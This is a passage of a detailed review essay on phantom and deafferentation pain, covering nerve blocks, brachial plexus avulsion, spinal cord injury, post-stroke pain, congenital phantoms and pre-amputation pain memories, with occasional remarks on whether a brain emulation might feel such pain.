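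The trial by Ilfeld and colleagues gives some support to a central contribution, because the relief lasted for weeks after the infusion. If the nerves had resumed firing as before and nothing else had changed, the pain should have returned in full, as it usually does after a single injection. The researchers suspected that nerve signals sustain loops of activity that keep the brain's map abnormal, and that several days without those signals would give the map time to recover. The nerves might also have become less excitable. The researchers accept that the trial can't identify the precise cause, but they consider it strong evidence that abnormal input from the nerves often maintains the pain.

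Other observations are harder to explain by nerve firing. Plaut notes that spinal anaesthesia has brought on phantom sensations and pain in people who had never had either. *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* describes a patient whose phantom pain began after an injection that should have reduced input from the leg. One participant in the trial had worse phantom pain two days into the infusion, and it eased after a doctor removed the tubes. Vaso and colleagues regard flare-ups after a spinal block as rare and suggest that cold or rapidly injected fluid may briefly excite the nerve cells. That could explain a short burst of pain, but it is less convincing for pain that begins two days later. Some people also have severe pain after a root avulsion, even though no signals from the limb can enter the cord.

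An emulation might feel pain even if it did not simulate a damaged nerve. If the original person's brain was already sensitised, a faithful copy would be too, and harmless synthetic signals might hurt. This is an inference from patients, and it depends on how much of the sensitisation is in the brain rather than the spinal cord, which an emulation might leave out.

### Accounts that combine nerves and brain

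Recent reviews mostly attribute the pain to both the nerves and the brain. Wu and colleagues treat the nerves as a key factor but not the only one, because the pain can begin immediately after an amputation and anaesthetic blocks don't always remove it. Neither reason is strong. A block below the ganglia can fail even if all the pain comes from the nerves. Two of the people whose pain stopped after a spinal block had lost their legs only five and seven days before, so early pain can also depend on nerve signals.

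Satala and colleagues describe a process that starts with nerve injury. Abnormal signals sensitise the spinal cord, and changes in the brain may then allow the pain to persist without continuing input from the nerves. They say phantom pain itself demonstrates that pain can last without such input, but the recordings and blocks suggest that the remaining nerves are often active. Satala and colleagues are more cautious about the mechanisms, and call current models provisional.

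Hanani (2025) argues in *How Do Peripheral Neurons and Glial Cells Participate in Pain Alleviation* that interest in central sensitisation has led some researchers to play down the role of the nerves. He cites the ganglion injections as evidence that abnormal firing in sensory cells causes several severe kinds of pain.

An explanation that combines the nerves and the brain can fit almost any result unless it specifies how much each contributes and when. If pain gradually became independent of the nerves, nerve blocks should work less well in people who lost their limbs long ago. Vaso and colleagues saw no such decline in people whose amputations were days, years or decades old. Their study was too small to rule out the possibility that a minority of amputees have pain that no longer depends on the nerves.

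## Can pain arise when no signal from the body part reaches the brain?

People can feel pain in a part of the body whose signals can't reach the brain through the spinal cord. The clearest evidence comes from paraplegic people who still had severe pain below their injury after surgeons removed a whole section of the cord. But the brain may not produce this pain alone, because nerve cells in the cord above the gap still send signals to the brain. Pain after a stroke may depend more directly on the body. In one small study, numbing the nerves of the painful limb stopped the pain in seven of eight people.

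### Pain after nerve roots tear from the cord

An avulsion of the brachial plexus tears the arm's nerve roots out of the spinal cord, but the pathway from the dorsal horn to the cortex remains. Melzack (1990) reports in *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix* that most people with this injury feel a phantom "third arm", which is usually extremely painful. Amputating the useless arm doesn't help, he writes in Scientific American's *Phantom Limbs*. The case report *Brachial Plexus Avulsion* describes a young man whose left arm was completely paralysed and largely numb after a motorcycle crash, but who had sudden, intense pains like electric shocks in the hand.

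*Dorsal Root Entry Zone Lesioning for Brachial Plexus Avulsion Injuries* (Chalil, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 90% of people with an avulsion have pain from the loss of input. An Italian study described in *Neuropathic Pain Related to Peripheral Neuropathies According to the IASP Grading System* found neuropathic pain in 60 of 107 people (56%), but it included all traumatic injuries to the plexus, some of which leave the roots attached. Injuries on the cord side of the ganglion tend to hurt more, as Lopez and Sdrulla (2021) note in *Success with dorsal root entry zone lesioning*.

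The pain typically starts several days after the injury, and in up to 20% of people with a plexus injury it becomes severe and resists treatment, according to *Usefulness of screening tools in the evaluation of long-term effectiveness of DREZ lesioning*. Because the injury cuts off the input immediately, the delay suggests that the pain depends on some change that follows the loss.

One proposed change is in the dorsal horn, where cells that no longer receive signals from the arm may become overexcitable and fire without a stimulus. The person would feel this activity as pain in the arm, because the cells used to relay signals from it. If this is right, destroying the cells should stop the pain.

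Surgeons do this by making a row of small lesions in the dorsal root entry zone, the strip of spinal cord where the sensory roots enter. They mainly target the outer layers of the dorsal horn. In *Dorsal root entry zone lesion*, Ferraresi, Basso and colleagues (2020) report a success rate of 74% after brachial plexus avulsion, but the benefit fades over time. In *Modified dorsal root entry zone lesioning for pain relief in cervical root avulsion injury*, Takai and Taniguchi (2020) also note that some pain can remain and that relief can decline.

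This is fairly good evidence that the dorsal horn contributes to avulsion pain, since patients hurt less after surgeons destroy part of the cord and leave the brain untouched. It is weaker evidence that the cells fire entirely by themselves, because the operation also destroys cells that may receive signals from intact neighbouring roots. The fading relief could mean that surviving cells become overactive in turn, or that the pain also has a source higher in the nervous system.

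Nerves outside the spinal cord may contribute to pain even after an avulsion. *Cervical selective nerve root injection alleviates chronic refractory pain after brachial plexus avulsion* describes a patient with a complete avulsion whose pain eased after repeated injections around nerve roots in the neck. The torn roots could not have carried signals into the cord, but intact roots nearby could have. This is a single case without a placebo, so it can't show that such signals usually cause the pain.

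### Pain below a complete spinal cord injury

After a complete spinal cord injury, the brain and the cord above the damage survive. Pain at the level of the injury can come from damaged nerve roots there, so pain further down, where the person has no feeling, is a better test of whether pain requires signals from the body part.

Many people with a spinal cord injury have no such pain. In *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury*, 96 of 182 people had neuropathic pain, but only 36 of the 182, or about 20%, had it well below the injury. *Cellular therapies for treating pain associated with spinal cord injury* cites a study of 100 people in which 16% had pain below the injury over the first 26 weeks. Both figures include people with incomplete injuries, among whom neuropathic pain is more common.

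Pain after spinal cord injury often takes longer to appear than avulsion pain. All 20 people in *Assessment of neuropathic pain after spinal cord injury using quantitative pain drawings* had neuropathic pain. Nine developed it within a month and 17 within six months, but two developed it only after at least two years. People most often describe the pain as burning or like electric shocks. It can also involve the posture of a phantom. A patient quoted in Ludwig Guttmann's textbook *Spinal Cord Injuries* had a complete injury in the middle of the back and felt "as if someone were pulling my legs, trying to get them straight". The pulling grew tighter until the patient cried out.

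After a spinal cord injury that seems complete, signals from the legs might still reach the brain through a few surviving fibres, or bypass the cord through the sympathetic chain, a string of nerve clusters beside the spine that serves blood vessels and internal organs. Melzack and Loeser (1978), in *Phantom body pain in paraplegics*, tried to rule out both routes. They described five cases of severe pain after a cordectomy, an operation that removes one or more whole segments of the cord. No fibre could cross the gap, yet the patients still felt pain in particular parts of the body below it.

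Blocking or cutting the sympathetic nerves on both sides usually failed to relieve such pain, and some of the gaps were above where sympathetic signals from the legs, bladder and bowel enter the cord. Melzack and Loeser concluded that the pain must arise on the brain's side of the gap. They proposed that cells there, deprived of their usual input, fire in abnormal bursts and activate brain areas that locate sensations in the body and areas that produce pain.

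Melzack and Loeser's argument against surviving fibres is strong for their five patients. But five cases can't show how often pain persists without any connection through the cord. They also don't show that the pain starts in the brain, since it could start in the part of the cord above the gap, which is still connected to the brain. The body can also affect the pain indirectly. Melzack and Loeser accepted that a full bladder or a skin sore may change blood flow throughout the body, and that this could stimulate nerves above the gap, but they argued that such general changes couldn't explain pain in a particular knee or foot.

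### Injuries that are less complete than they seem

Most people with pain below a spinal cord injury have not had a section of cord removed, so surviving fibres may contribute to their pain. Doctors call an injury complete when an examination finds no feeling or movement in the lowest part of the body, but the examination can miss weak connections. *Neuropathic pain relief and altered brain networks after dorsal root entry zone microcoagulation* (Falci, Morse and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that stimulating a toe activates the touch cortex in up to half of people with apparently complete injuries.

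The most relevant fibres are in the spinothalamic tract, which carries pain and temperature signals up the spinal cord. Most people with neuropathic pain after an apparently complete loss of feeling have some working fibres there, according to *Tonic Cold Pain Temporal Summation and Translesional Cold Pressor Test-Induced Pronociception in Spinal Cord Injury*. These fibres might carry signals from below the injury, or fire abnormally because of inflammation around it. Either would help explain why pain is more common after incomplete injuries.

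Cells just above the injury are another possible source of the pain. They may be overactive and send signals through indirect pathways to brain cells that once received input from the legs, which would make the legs seem to hurt. In *Segmental hypersensitivity and spinothalamic function in spinal cord injury pain*, Finnerup, Sørensen and colleagues compared 10 people who had pain below an incomplete injury with 11 who had no neuropathic pain. Pain set off by a stimulus was more common in the first group, but damage to the spinothalamic tract was about as common in both. So damage to that tract doesn't seem to be enough to cause the pain, and overexcitable cells near the injury may be needed as well.

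The direct evidence for overactive cells comes from operations on eight people with apparently complete spinal cord injuries and severe pain in areas without feeling. Before destroying any tissue, Falci and colleagues put an electrode into the dorsal root entry zone at different levels of the cord. They recorded for one second in each place and looked for high voltages, high frequencies and at least three rapid bursts. They found overactive areas both above and below the injuries.

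Surgeons then burned the overactive areas, and all eight people were almost free of pain when scanned about 12 days later. Two had refused surgery above the injury because they feared losing function, and their pain returned within two months. Of the six who had the full operation, five still had complete or nearly complete relief after a year, and the sixth had about half as much pain as before. All six lost feeling up to the highest level treated. One of them developed a new patch of pain at the new edge of the numb area and rated it 8 out of 10. This fits the idea that losing input can make cells near a border overactive, but one case can't establish it.

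The study had no placebo surgery, and the surgeons had warned the two people who relapsed that partial treatment might not last. The recordings are brief, and the surgeons took their criteria for "pain-producing" activity from their own earlier work. Other surgeons have had poorer results. Ferraresi and colleagues say the operation does not relieve pain from spinal cord injury. In *Comparative outcomes of microsurgical dorsal root entry zone lesioning (DREZotomy) for intractable neuropathic pain*, seven of eight people with pain near the border of the injury had a lasting pain reduction of at least 70%, compared with none of four people whose pain spread widely below it. The dorsal horn near an injury therefore probably contributes to pain at the border, but its role in pain further down is less certain.

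The conclusion of an earlier study by the same surgeon conflicts with Melzack and Loeser's. Falci, Indeck and Barnkow (2018), in *Spinal cord injury below-level neuropathic pain relief with dorsal root entry zone microcoagulation*, treated three people whose spinal cords were completely severed. Surgery above the break had failed, but lesions only below it gave complete or nearly complete relief, with follow-up of one and a half to 11 years. If the pain started below the break, its signals must have bypassed the break, and the surgeons think they travelled through sympathetic nerves. In the 2024 study, they add that a temporary block may leave some sympathetic routes open, so a block that fails to relieve the pain doesn't rule out those routes.

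That is a fair criticism of the 1978 argument, but results from three people without a placebo comparison are weak evidence for a new pain pathway, and nobody has traced the pathway's whole course. Both people in the later study who had surgery only below the injury relapsed. Melzack and Loeser's patients remain the best evidence that pain can persist without signals from the painful part, although their cases no longer rule out every route by which such signals could reach the brain.

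### Pain after a stroke

A stroke leaves the nerves and spinal cord intact, and which parts of the sensory pathway survive beyond the damage depends on where the damage occurred. A stroke can cause central post-stroke pain, but this is much less common than pain after an avulsion or a cord injury. One population study cited in *Opioids in Post-stroke Pain* found definite cases in 3.5% of stroke patients and definite or probable cases in 5.8%. The risk is higher after a stroke in the thalamus, for which *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* gives estimates of 25% to 33%.

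Central poststroke pain commonly starts one to three months after the stroke, though it can take years, according to *Stroke-Induced Central Pain*. *Central Poststroke Pain* (Bashir, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2017) found it in six of 120 stroke survivors in Nigeria. Their pain was mostly burning and continuous, and affected the limbs or one side of the body.

In *Thalamic disinhibition hypothesis*, the neurobiologist A. D. Craig (1998) attributes this pain to lost inhibition. Craig argues that signals from nerve fibres that detect harmless cold normally inhibit another pathway, which responds to painful cold and other painful stimuli, so a cool object feels cool and doesn't burn. If a stroke damages the pathway for harmless cold, the pain pathway is no longer inhibited and the person feels burning. The theory fits the burning quality of the pain, but this is indirect support because burning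 is also common in other kinds of neuropathic pain.

Lost inhibition might also cause the thalamus to fire in abnormal bursts, which the cortex would process as if they came from the body. This could also happen after a spinal cord injury, when the thalamus loses its normal input. *Thalamic remodeling underlying below-level neuropathic pain following spinal cord injury* reports that several parts of the thalamus responded differently to stimuli about 30 days after a bruising injury to the cord. This shows that the thalamus changes after such an injury, but doesn't establish that it generates pain.

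The human evidence is also indirect. *Electroencephalographic Predictors of Neuropathic Pain in Subacute Spinal Cord Injury* used scalp electrodes to record brain rhythms and found weaker alpha rhythms over the parietal cortex in people who had pain, or later developed it, than in those who stayed free of pain. Some had this change before they felt any pain, so it could not simply be an effect of being in pain. But scalp recordings can't show that bursts in the thalamus caused the change. Falci and colleagues found no significant difference in the thalamus's connections between people with severe pain and those with little or none, and no change in these connections when surgery relieved the pain. Their scans were too slow to detect bursts, so these results count only weakly against the theory.

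*How central is central poststroke pain?* (Haroutounian, Ford and colleagues, 2018) describes eight people with central poststroke pain who had lidocaine injected around the nerves of a painful arm or leg. Within 30 minutes, the pain stopped completely in seven and fell by more than half in the eighth. The median score fell from 6.5 out of 10 to 0. Numbing the limb should have had no effect if the thalamus generated the pain on its own. The paper concludes that oversensitive cells in the brain probably misinterpret ordinary signals from the limb as pain.

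Everyone in the study knew they were receiving an active treatment, and some lidocaine also enters the blood and could act on the brain. A trial listed by MedPath was designed to compare two anaesthetics with salt-water injections, without patients or doctors knowing which was given. An experiment in mice supports the opposite conclusion. In *Functional characterization of a mouse model for central post-stroke pain*, drugs that blocked parts of the pain system in the nerves and spinal cord did not reduce the animals' oversensitivity after damage to the thalamus, whereas lidocaine in the damaged area had an effect. However, the experiment measured reactions to stimuli, which may have a different cause from the constant pain patients report.

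### Why many people have no pain

As with amputations, losing input doesn't always lead to pain. In the Italian study, 44% of people with a brachial plexus injury had no neuropathic pain, and *Long-term outcome and predictors of neurological recovery in cervical spinal cord injury* cites a pooled estimate implying that 47% of people with a spinal cord injury have none. The great majority of people who have a stroke never develop central pain, and most don't even after a stroke in the thalamus.

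The place and extent of the damage explain some of the difference. Nerve tests in the Italian study suggested that people with neuropathic pain had more severe damage. Most avulsion pain corresponds to a torn lower root of the plexus. Stroke pain is more likely after damage to the ventral posterior part of the thalamus, a main relay for touch and pain.

But people with similar losses can differ in whether they have pain. *Multimodal sensory evaluation of neuropathic spinal cord injury pain* (Opsommer, Korogod and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 people who had neuropathic pain after a spinal cord injury with 12 who did not. The researchers tested feeling in the skin and measured the brain's responses to heat and laser pulses. The results were abnormal in both groups and did not differ between them. The study gives no sign that losing more feeling makes pain more likely, though with so few people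 it could have missed a modest difference.

All these people still had a living body, and none of their injuries cut the brain off from the whole body at once. The absence of pain in many of them is therefore only indirect evidence about an emulation with no input at all.

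## Do people born without a limb feel a phantom?

Some people born without a limb feel a phantom of it, but most don't, and very few feel pain in it. Even a few such cases are important, because these people have no memory of the limb. One explanation is that the body schema, the brain's working model of the body's parts and their positions, is innate. According to this hypothesis, the schema starts as a plan of a whole body and needs no experience of the limb. If so, an emulation would inherit the plan with the rest of the brain.

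### The case for an inborn plan

In 1836, the physiologist Gabriel Valentin examined four people born with one incomplete arm, and all of them described phantoms much like those of amputees. One, a 19-year-old with no fingers on her left hand, felt a normal palm and all five fingers. Valentin also pressed on nerves in the stump, which produced tingling in the phantom fingers that those nerves would normally serve. He took this as a sign that the reports were genuine, but his subjects may have known which fingers should tingle from having knocked the nerve in their other elbow.

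Hilti and Brugger (2009), in *Incarnation and animation*, describe how researchers then overlooked this work for more than a century. In 1915, the neurologist Arnold Pick stated as fact that people born without a limb have no phantoms. He offered no observations of his own and cited nobody else's, but later writers relied on him as the main authority.

Researchers who accept these phantoms disagree about how much of the plan is inborn. Abramson and Feibel wrote in 1981 that DNA encodes the structural basis of a phantom. Melzack made a more moderate claim in his neuromatrix theory. *“Imprisoned” in pain* recounts that his evidence for an inborn network was that even children born without a limb can feel it, and can feel pain in it. But he also thought that sensation and movement kept reshaping this network. That makes his theory hard to refute, because someone without a phantom may have lost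 a part of the plan that they never used. *The earliest sense of self and others* (Gallagher and Meltzoff, 1996) adds a different kind of evidence, that very young infants can imitate other people.

A fetus moves a great deal, and Hilti and Brugger suggest that its brain could build a model of the body from those movements before birth, so an inborn plan of the body need not be genetic.

### How often these phantoms occur

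The largest group of people born without a limb in Hilti and Brugger's review comes from *Phantom limbs in people with congenital limb deficiency or amputation in early childhood* (Melzack, Israel and colleagues, 1997). Of 76 people with a limb absent or deformed from birth, 15 (about 20%) had a phantom. *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees* (Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues, 1998) reports 12%, apparently counting those 15 as a share of the whole sample, which also included people who had lost a limb before the age of six. If so, the sample was about 125 people, and about half of the early amputees had phantoms.

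Hilti and Brugger cite the 1997 study as evidence that phantoms of this kind first appear early in life. Some people notice them only after a minor injury to the stump, as three of four people did in an earlier study by Saadah and Melzack.

Other surveys mostly give lower figures. Wilkins and colleagues found phantoms in only two of 27 children and teenagers born without a limb (7%), compared with 23 of 33 who had lost one through surgery or an accident (70%). The average across group studies in Hilti and Brugger's review is 16.1%, but this seems to include the phantoms from seven single case reports without counting the people. Without those reports, their table gives 53 phantoms among 372 people, or 14%. Also leaving out two tiny studies in which everyone had a phantom lowers the figure to about one in eight.

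Even that estimate may be too high or too low. Wilkins and colleagues sent 247 letters, but only 60 families took part. Five parents declined because their child had been born without the limb and had no phantom, so the survey probably missed more children without phantoms than with them. On the other hand, Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) complain that some researchers have not asked about phantoms in people born without a limb because they assumed such phantoms couldn't exist.

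### A.Z.

In 2000, a team led by the neuropsychologist Peter Brugger reported tests of A.Z., a 44-year-old woman born without forearms or legs. She had felt a complete body for as long as she could remember. Her phantom hands and feet were more vivid than her phantom forearms and lower legs, and some of her phantom toes were missing.

Several tests suggested that she was not inventing this. When researchers asked her to fold her phantom arms, she said the left lay on top of the right. When asked to fold them the other way, she looked uncomfortable and said it felt "extremely awkward", as it does for most people with arms. She also tried to copy drawings of hand postures with her phantom fingers and rated how vivid each posture felt. Her ratings matched those of people with hands who imagined the same postures, and she gave a very low rating to a position that a real ring finger can't reach.

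Funk and colleagues then tested whether her phantoms affected how she saw other people's hands. When two pictures of a hand in different positions flash in turn, viewers see a single hand moving between them. People with hands see it take the shortest path if the pictures alternate quickly, even if no real hand could follow that path, but see a longer, possible path if the pictures alternate slowly. A.Z. saw the same change, while C.L., who was born without arms and had never had a phantom, saw the impossible path at every speed. This is good evidence that A.Z.'s brain contained some working model of a hand, though it doesn't show where the model came from.

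When A.Z. moved her phantom hands in a brain scanner, activity appeared in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and in the parietal cortex, which combines vision with bodily feeling, but not in the primary touch and movement areas. When she moved her upper arms, activity spread into the area normally used by the hand. In amputees with vivid phantoms, by contrast, moving the phantom activates the hand's own area.

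The team also used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sets off activity in the cortex below it. Stimulating the touch and movement areas produced feelings in the phantom hand and fingers on the opposite side of the body. Stimulating the premotor and parietal areas also produced these feelings, even though the stump muscles did not respond.

*Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports that the same kind of stimulation evoked no sense of movement in the missing hand in four people who had no phantoms. Their brains may contain no representation of the hand, or may inhibit it so strongly that stimulation can't activate it. The paper also notes that amputees feel an immediate twitch in the phantom when stimulated, whereas A.Z. never reported twitches. Her phantom may therefore have depended on a different kind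 of representation, one less closely tied to the control of hand movement.

### Could experience produce the phantom instead?

An inborn plan would explain why someone can feel a limb they never had, but several kinds of experience might explain it too. Sceptics have also questioned the reports. In 1914, a doctor called Sohn attributed a young woman's phantom hand to her wish for a complete body, but that doesn't easily explain why the hand hurt. Skoyles raised a better objection in 1990, warning that children easily pick up on leading questions. Many of the early reports came from children. But wishes and leading questions don't readily explain why some people feel a thumb and little finger with nothing between them, or why phantom big toes are more common than phantom calves.

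Signals from the stump may produce some of these phantoms. In 1961, the psychologist Marianne Simmel interviewed 27 people with incomplete arms, and two 10-year-old girls reported phantoms. One had no fingers, only a small thumb that she could move. Simmel thought unusually large movements of this thumb created the illusion of a finger. She attributed the other girl's report to suggestion. Acupuncture needles in the stump made two young women suddenly feel a full arm with a hand and five fingers. These signals could set off a phantom, but they don't explain why it has the form of a hand.

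That form might come from the opposite limb. Signals from an existing hand could cross between the two halves of the brain and create a weak copy of that hand on the other side. This can't explain the phantoms of A.Z., who had no hands or feet to copy.

Movement before birth might also explain these phantoms. By about 12 weeks of gestation, a fetus can bring its thumb accurately to its mouth. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher and colleagues proposed in 1998 that the brain has an inborn program linking hand and mouth, and that activity in the mouth part also activates the hand part. But this doesn't explain phantom legs, and a fetus can't learn from moving a limb that never grew. Complete absence of a limb arises before the eighth week, whereas other limbs form and are then damaged in the womb. People in the second group may have had some experience of the limb, as well as nerve injury. Studies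 that combine the two groups can't separate the effects of an inborn plan from those of a very early amputation.

People born without a limb also see other people's limbs all their lives. A woman born without arms or legs wrote that she both saw and felt her sister's movements. In *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, Longo, Long and Haggard (2012) present learning from the sight of other people's bodies as the main alternative to an inborn organisation of the cortex. This explanation fits the activity in A.Z.'s premotor and parietal areas, which also respond when people watch others move. But watching doesn't always create a model of a hand. In 2007, Gazzola and colleagues scanned two people born without hands as they watched hand actions, and found activity in the areas these two people used to plan movements of their own mouths and feet.

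*A critical review of congenital phantom limb cases and a developmental theory* (Price, 2006) combines several of these explanations. In this theory, people learn their body image from experience before and after birth. Connections between parts of the cortex contribute to it, as do mirror neurons, which respond both when a person makes a movement and when they see someone else make it. Using a prosthesis may also teach the brain to expect a limb. The theory covers more cases than any single explanation, including people missing both arms, but its many possible causes make it difficult to test.

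Neither watching others nor an inborn plan of the body explains why only a minority have phantoms. C.L. had presumably seen other people's hands for more than 40 years, and would also have had the plan if everyone is born with it, but felt no phantom. Perhaps the plan usually fades without use, and signals from the stump occasionally preserve or revive it. That would explain the phantoms that first appeared after an injury to the stump, but so would a body image learned by watching others.

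### The missing hand's area in people born with one hand

When an adult loses a hand, the brain's map of that hand can stay stable for years. In people born with one hand, other body parts use the area where that map would have been. Hahamy, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *Representation of Multiple Body Parts in the Missing-Hand Territory of Congenital One-Handers*, filmed 17 such people and 24 people with two hands doing everyday tasks, such as wrapping a present. The people with one hand made more use of their lower face, legs and nearby objects.

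In the scanner, people born without one hand moved their lips, toes, shortened arm and intact hand in turn. Moving the lips, toes or shortened arm produced more activity in the missing hand's area than in the matching area of two-handed people, but moving the intact hand did not. The toe result was the weakest, and the increase was not clearly limited to the side of the brain that contains the missing hand's area. That area also contained less GABA, a chemical that damps brain activity, and this lower level might allow weak signals from other body parts to have more effect.

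Hahamy and colleagues suggest that the missing hand's brain area may serve whichever body parts people use in place of the hand. The feet are a good test because their own brain area isn't next to the hand's. But people who relied more on other body parts did not show more activity from those parts in the missing hand's area, so the link with use remains uncertain.

These results are evidence against a fixed inborn map that reserves this area for the hand. They are weaker evidence against an inborn plan of the whole body, because an area that responds to the lips can still contain a faint representation of a hand. The plan could also be in other areas, such as those that were active in A.Z. People might inherit the area's connections to the rest of the brain, which make it suitable for skilled actions with any body part.

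### Why pain is even rarer

Only one of the 27 young people whom Wilkins and colleagues surveyed had pain in a limb missing from birth. The pain occurred about once a month, lasted minutes and reached an intensity of 7 out of 10. Touching the stump or using a prosthesis could set it off, and the stump also hurt.

Larger numbers come from a survey in Germany. Diers, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of phantom phenomena in congenital and early-life amputees*, found little phantom pain among people who had been born without a limb or lost it before the age of five. Diers, Schredl and colleagues (2025), in *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, break down the figures for those who remembered at least some of their dreams:

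| When the limb was missing or lost | People | Had phantom pain | Had an intact body in some dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| From birth, no later surgery on it | 50 | 0% | 30% |
| From birth, with later surgery on it | 25 | 8% | 48% |
| Birth to age 2 | 35 | 6% | 31% |
| Age 3–4 | 34 | 9% | 56% |
| Age 5–6 | 38 | 29% | 53% |
| After age 18 | 1,533 | 67% | 75% |

The first row covers only 50 people, so the true rate of pain could still be as high as about 6%. The dreams don't show whether the body plan is inborn. People could dream of an intact body either because they were born with a plan of one or because they see other people's bodies every day.

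The 8% in the second row is only two people and may be chance, but it raises the possibility that surgery causes some of the pain attributed to a limb missing from birth. One child in the Canadian survey was born with an incomplete limb, and surgeons removed a tiny finger bud from it. The child later had phantom sensations and pain, but only where the bud had been, as one would expect if cut nerves were the cause.

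Diers and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low rate of pain. The brain may receive fewer pain signals from the stump when the limb was missing from birth or lost very early, and a young nervous system may adapt better. Hahamy and colleagues report that the lips take over the brain's hand area in people born with one hand, yet these people have no phantom pain, so this change is not enough to cause pain.

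A brain that has never received signals from a limb therefore seems to be at little risk of pain in it. An emulation of an adult who grew up with a whole body would start with a brain more like those in the last row of the table, so the low rate among people born without a limb is little reason to expect the emulation to avoid phantom pain. The table can't show how much the absence of cut nerves would lower the risk, because people who lose a limb as adults have both a brain accustomed to the limb and nerves that were cut when fully grown.

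## Does pain before an amputation return in the phantom?

Some amputees recognise their phantom pain from before the operation, but the descriptions they gave at that time match it less often than they believe. People who were in pain before losing a limb are also more likely to have phantom pain, at least in the first few months. It is uncertain whether the earlier pain causes the later pain. Doctors have tried to prevent phantom pain by blocking nerve signals around the time of surgery, with conflicting results.

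### Phantoms that repeat an earlier injury

Katz and Melzack (1990), in *Pain 'memories' in phantom limbs*, collected reports from the previous hundred years of old pains returning after amputation. In one, an ill-fitting plaster cast had given a woman painful ulcers around her Achilles tendon. The ulcers had healed completely by the time surgeons amputated the leg several months later for an unrelated reason. She had no phantom pain for six years. Then an injection into her stump instantly brought back the pain of the ulcers, and it was permanent. In another, a man felt an old ice-skate injury again when a doctor applied painful stimuli to his stump.

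A phantom can also keep an earlier posture. After a brachial plexus avulsion or a spinal cord injury, some people feel the limb fixed in the uncomfortable position it was in at the moment of the accident, even when they can see it lying somewhere else.

Katz and Melzack also interviewed 68 amputees. One woman had had an extremely painful ulcer in her big toe before the amputation. She said of the phantom toe, "I'm feeling the hole is there and it's paining me!" It felt as though her doctor was still cleaning the ulcer and packing it with cotton. A man whose surgeon had once operated on his injured leg without anaesthetic often woke at night in a panic, feeling the old wound on his phantom shin. A few of the repeated sensations were painless. One young man again felt the relief of pressure he had felt when an ambulance crew cut off his boot. But 49 of the 55 repeated sensations that people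 described had originally been painful.

### How closely the pains match

Forty-four of the 68 people had been in pain at or near the time of the amputation, and 25 of them (57%) said that at least one of those pains had persisted or come back in the phantom. Katz and Melzack counted a pain only if the person was certain about it and said that it had the same quality and location as before. They avoided leading questions and didn't tell recruits that they were interested in earlier pain. But they had no descriptions of the pain from before the operations, which had taken place almost five years earlier on average, so each person had to compare the phantom pain with a memory.

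Jensen, Krebs and colleagues (1985), in *Immediate and long-term phantom limb pain in amputees*, avoided most of this problem by interviewing 58 people the day before an amputation, and again eight days, six months and two years after it. They sorted each pain into one of three general locations and used 14 words to describe its character. Both location and character were similar in 36% of patients after eight days, but in only 10% after six months and after two years. Location alone was similar in 74% at eight days and 45% at two years. These matches in location are weak evidence that the earlier pain had returned, because phantom pain is usually in the foot or hand, and with only three possible locations many pains would match by chance.

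Katz and Melzack argued that this method missed real matches. Fourteen words can't describe the pain of an ingrown toenail or a splinter under a fingernail. Many of the patients had probably had leg pain brought on by walking, which seldom returns. In Katz and Melzack's own study, only one of 21 people with a history of such pain felt it in the phantom. Seventeen of Jensen's patients also had no pain on the day before surgery and had to describe their earlier pain from memory. These are good reasons to think 10% may be too low.

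A later study, *The influence of preamputation pain on postamputation stump and phantom pain* (Nikolajsen, Ilkjær and colleagues, 1997), collected much more detailed descriptions of pain from 56 people the day before they lost a leg. Patients said where the pain was and described it with ten set words, a longer standard questionnaire and their own words. Six months after the amputation, 41% said their phantom pain was similar to the earlier pain. Nikolajsen (2012) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Postamputation pain*, that the descriptions from before and after the amputation were no more alike in people who claimed a similarity than in people who didn't.

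The 1997 comparison is the strongest evidence against relying on what amputees remember. Katz and Melzack had accepted that people misjudge how intense a past pain was, typically remembering severe pain as worse and mild pain as milder. But they thought people remember the quality of a pain fairly well, and that recognising a pain they still feel is easier than recalling one that has gone. The comparison suggests that people often get the quality wrong too, perhaps because they explain a strange new pain by comparing it to a familiar one. It doesn't rule out a true repetition in a few people, because a group average could hide their close matches.

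### A sensitised spinal cord or a stored memory

Pain before an amputation could sensitise the spinal cord, so that signals from the cut nerves hurt more afterwards. To look for signs of this, Nikolajsen's group pressed on the limbs of 35 people before amputation and measured how much pressure caused pain. People who were more sensitive had more stump and phantom pain a week after the operation, but not at six months.

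Experiments on rats also support a short-term effect. In *Development of a Phantom Limb Pain Model in Rats* (2021), researchers cut the nerves of a leg, and rats whose leg had already been injured then injured themselves more severely. The timing of the earlier pain may matter. Katz and Melzack cite an experiment in which rats began to injure themselves sooner if researchers had injected an irritant into the paw an hour before cutting its sensory nerve roots. An injection four weeks before made almost no difference.

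Katz and Melzack proposed that the brain also stores the pain. In their theory, pain that is intense or prolonged enough leaves a lasting record of its quality and location. Later, signals that resemble only part of the original input can reactivate the whole record, as the injection into the woman's stump may have done. Losing the limb's normal signals might also remove an inhibition that had kept the record inactive. They thought the person's distress was a new reaction each time, not part of the record. The two mechanisms could work together if overexcitable cells in the spinal cord send the signals that reactivate the record.

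If sensitisation were the only cause, earlier pain should make phantom pain stronger and easier to trigger. The new pain might be in the same place, because different cells in the cord serve different parts of the limb, but sensitisation wouldn't explain why it felt like a hole packed with cotton. A stored memory could preserve that kind of detail. It could also preserve painless sensations and pains that had gone long before the operation, but Katz and Melzack found few of either. Six people had a phantom pain matching one they had recovered from before the amputation, compared with 25 whose phantom pain matched one they still had at the time. This fits a sensitisation that fades, but people may also be worse at recognising older pains.

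Katz and Melzack also cite a patient who still felt an ingrown toenail after a complete break in the spinal cord. Signals from overexcitable cells below the break should not have reached the brain through the cord, so the case favours storage above the break. But it is only one case, and a few fibres may have survived the injury. Nerve blocks can't show where the pain memory is stored, because a stored memory might still need nerve signals to activate it.

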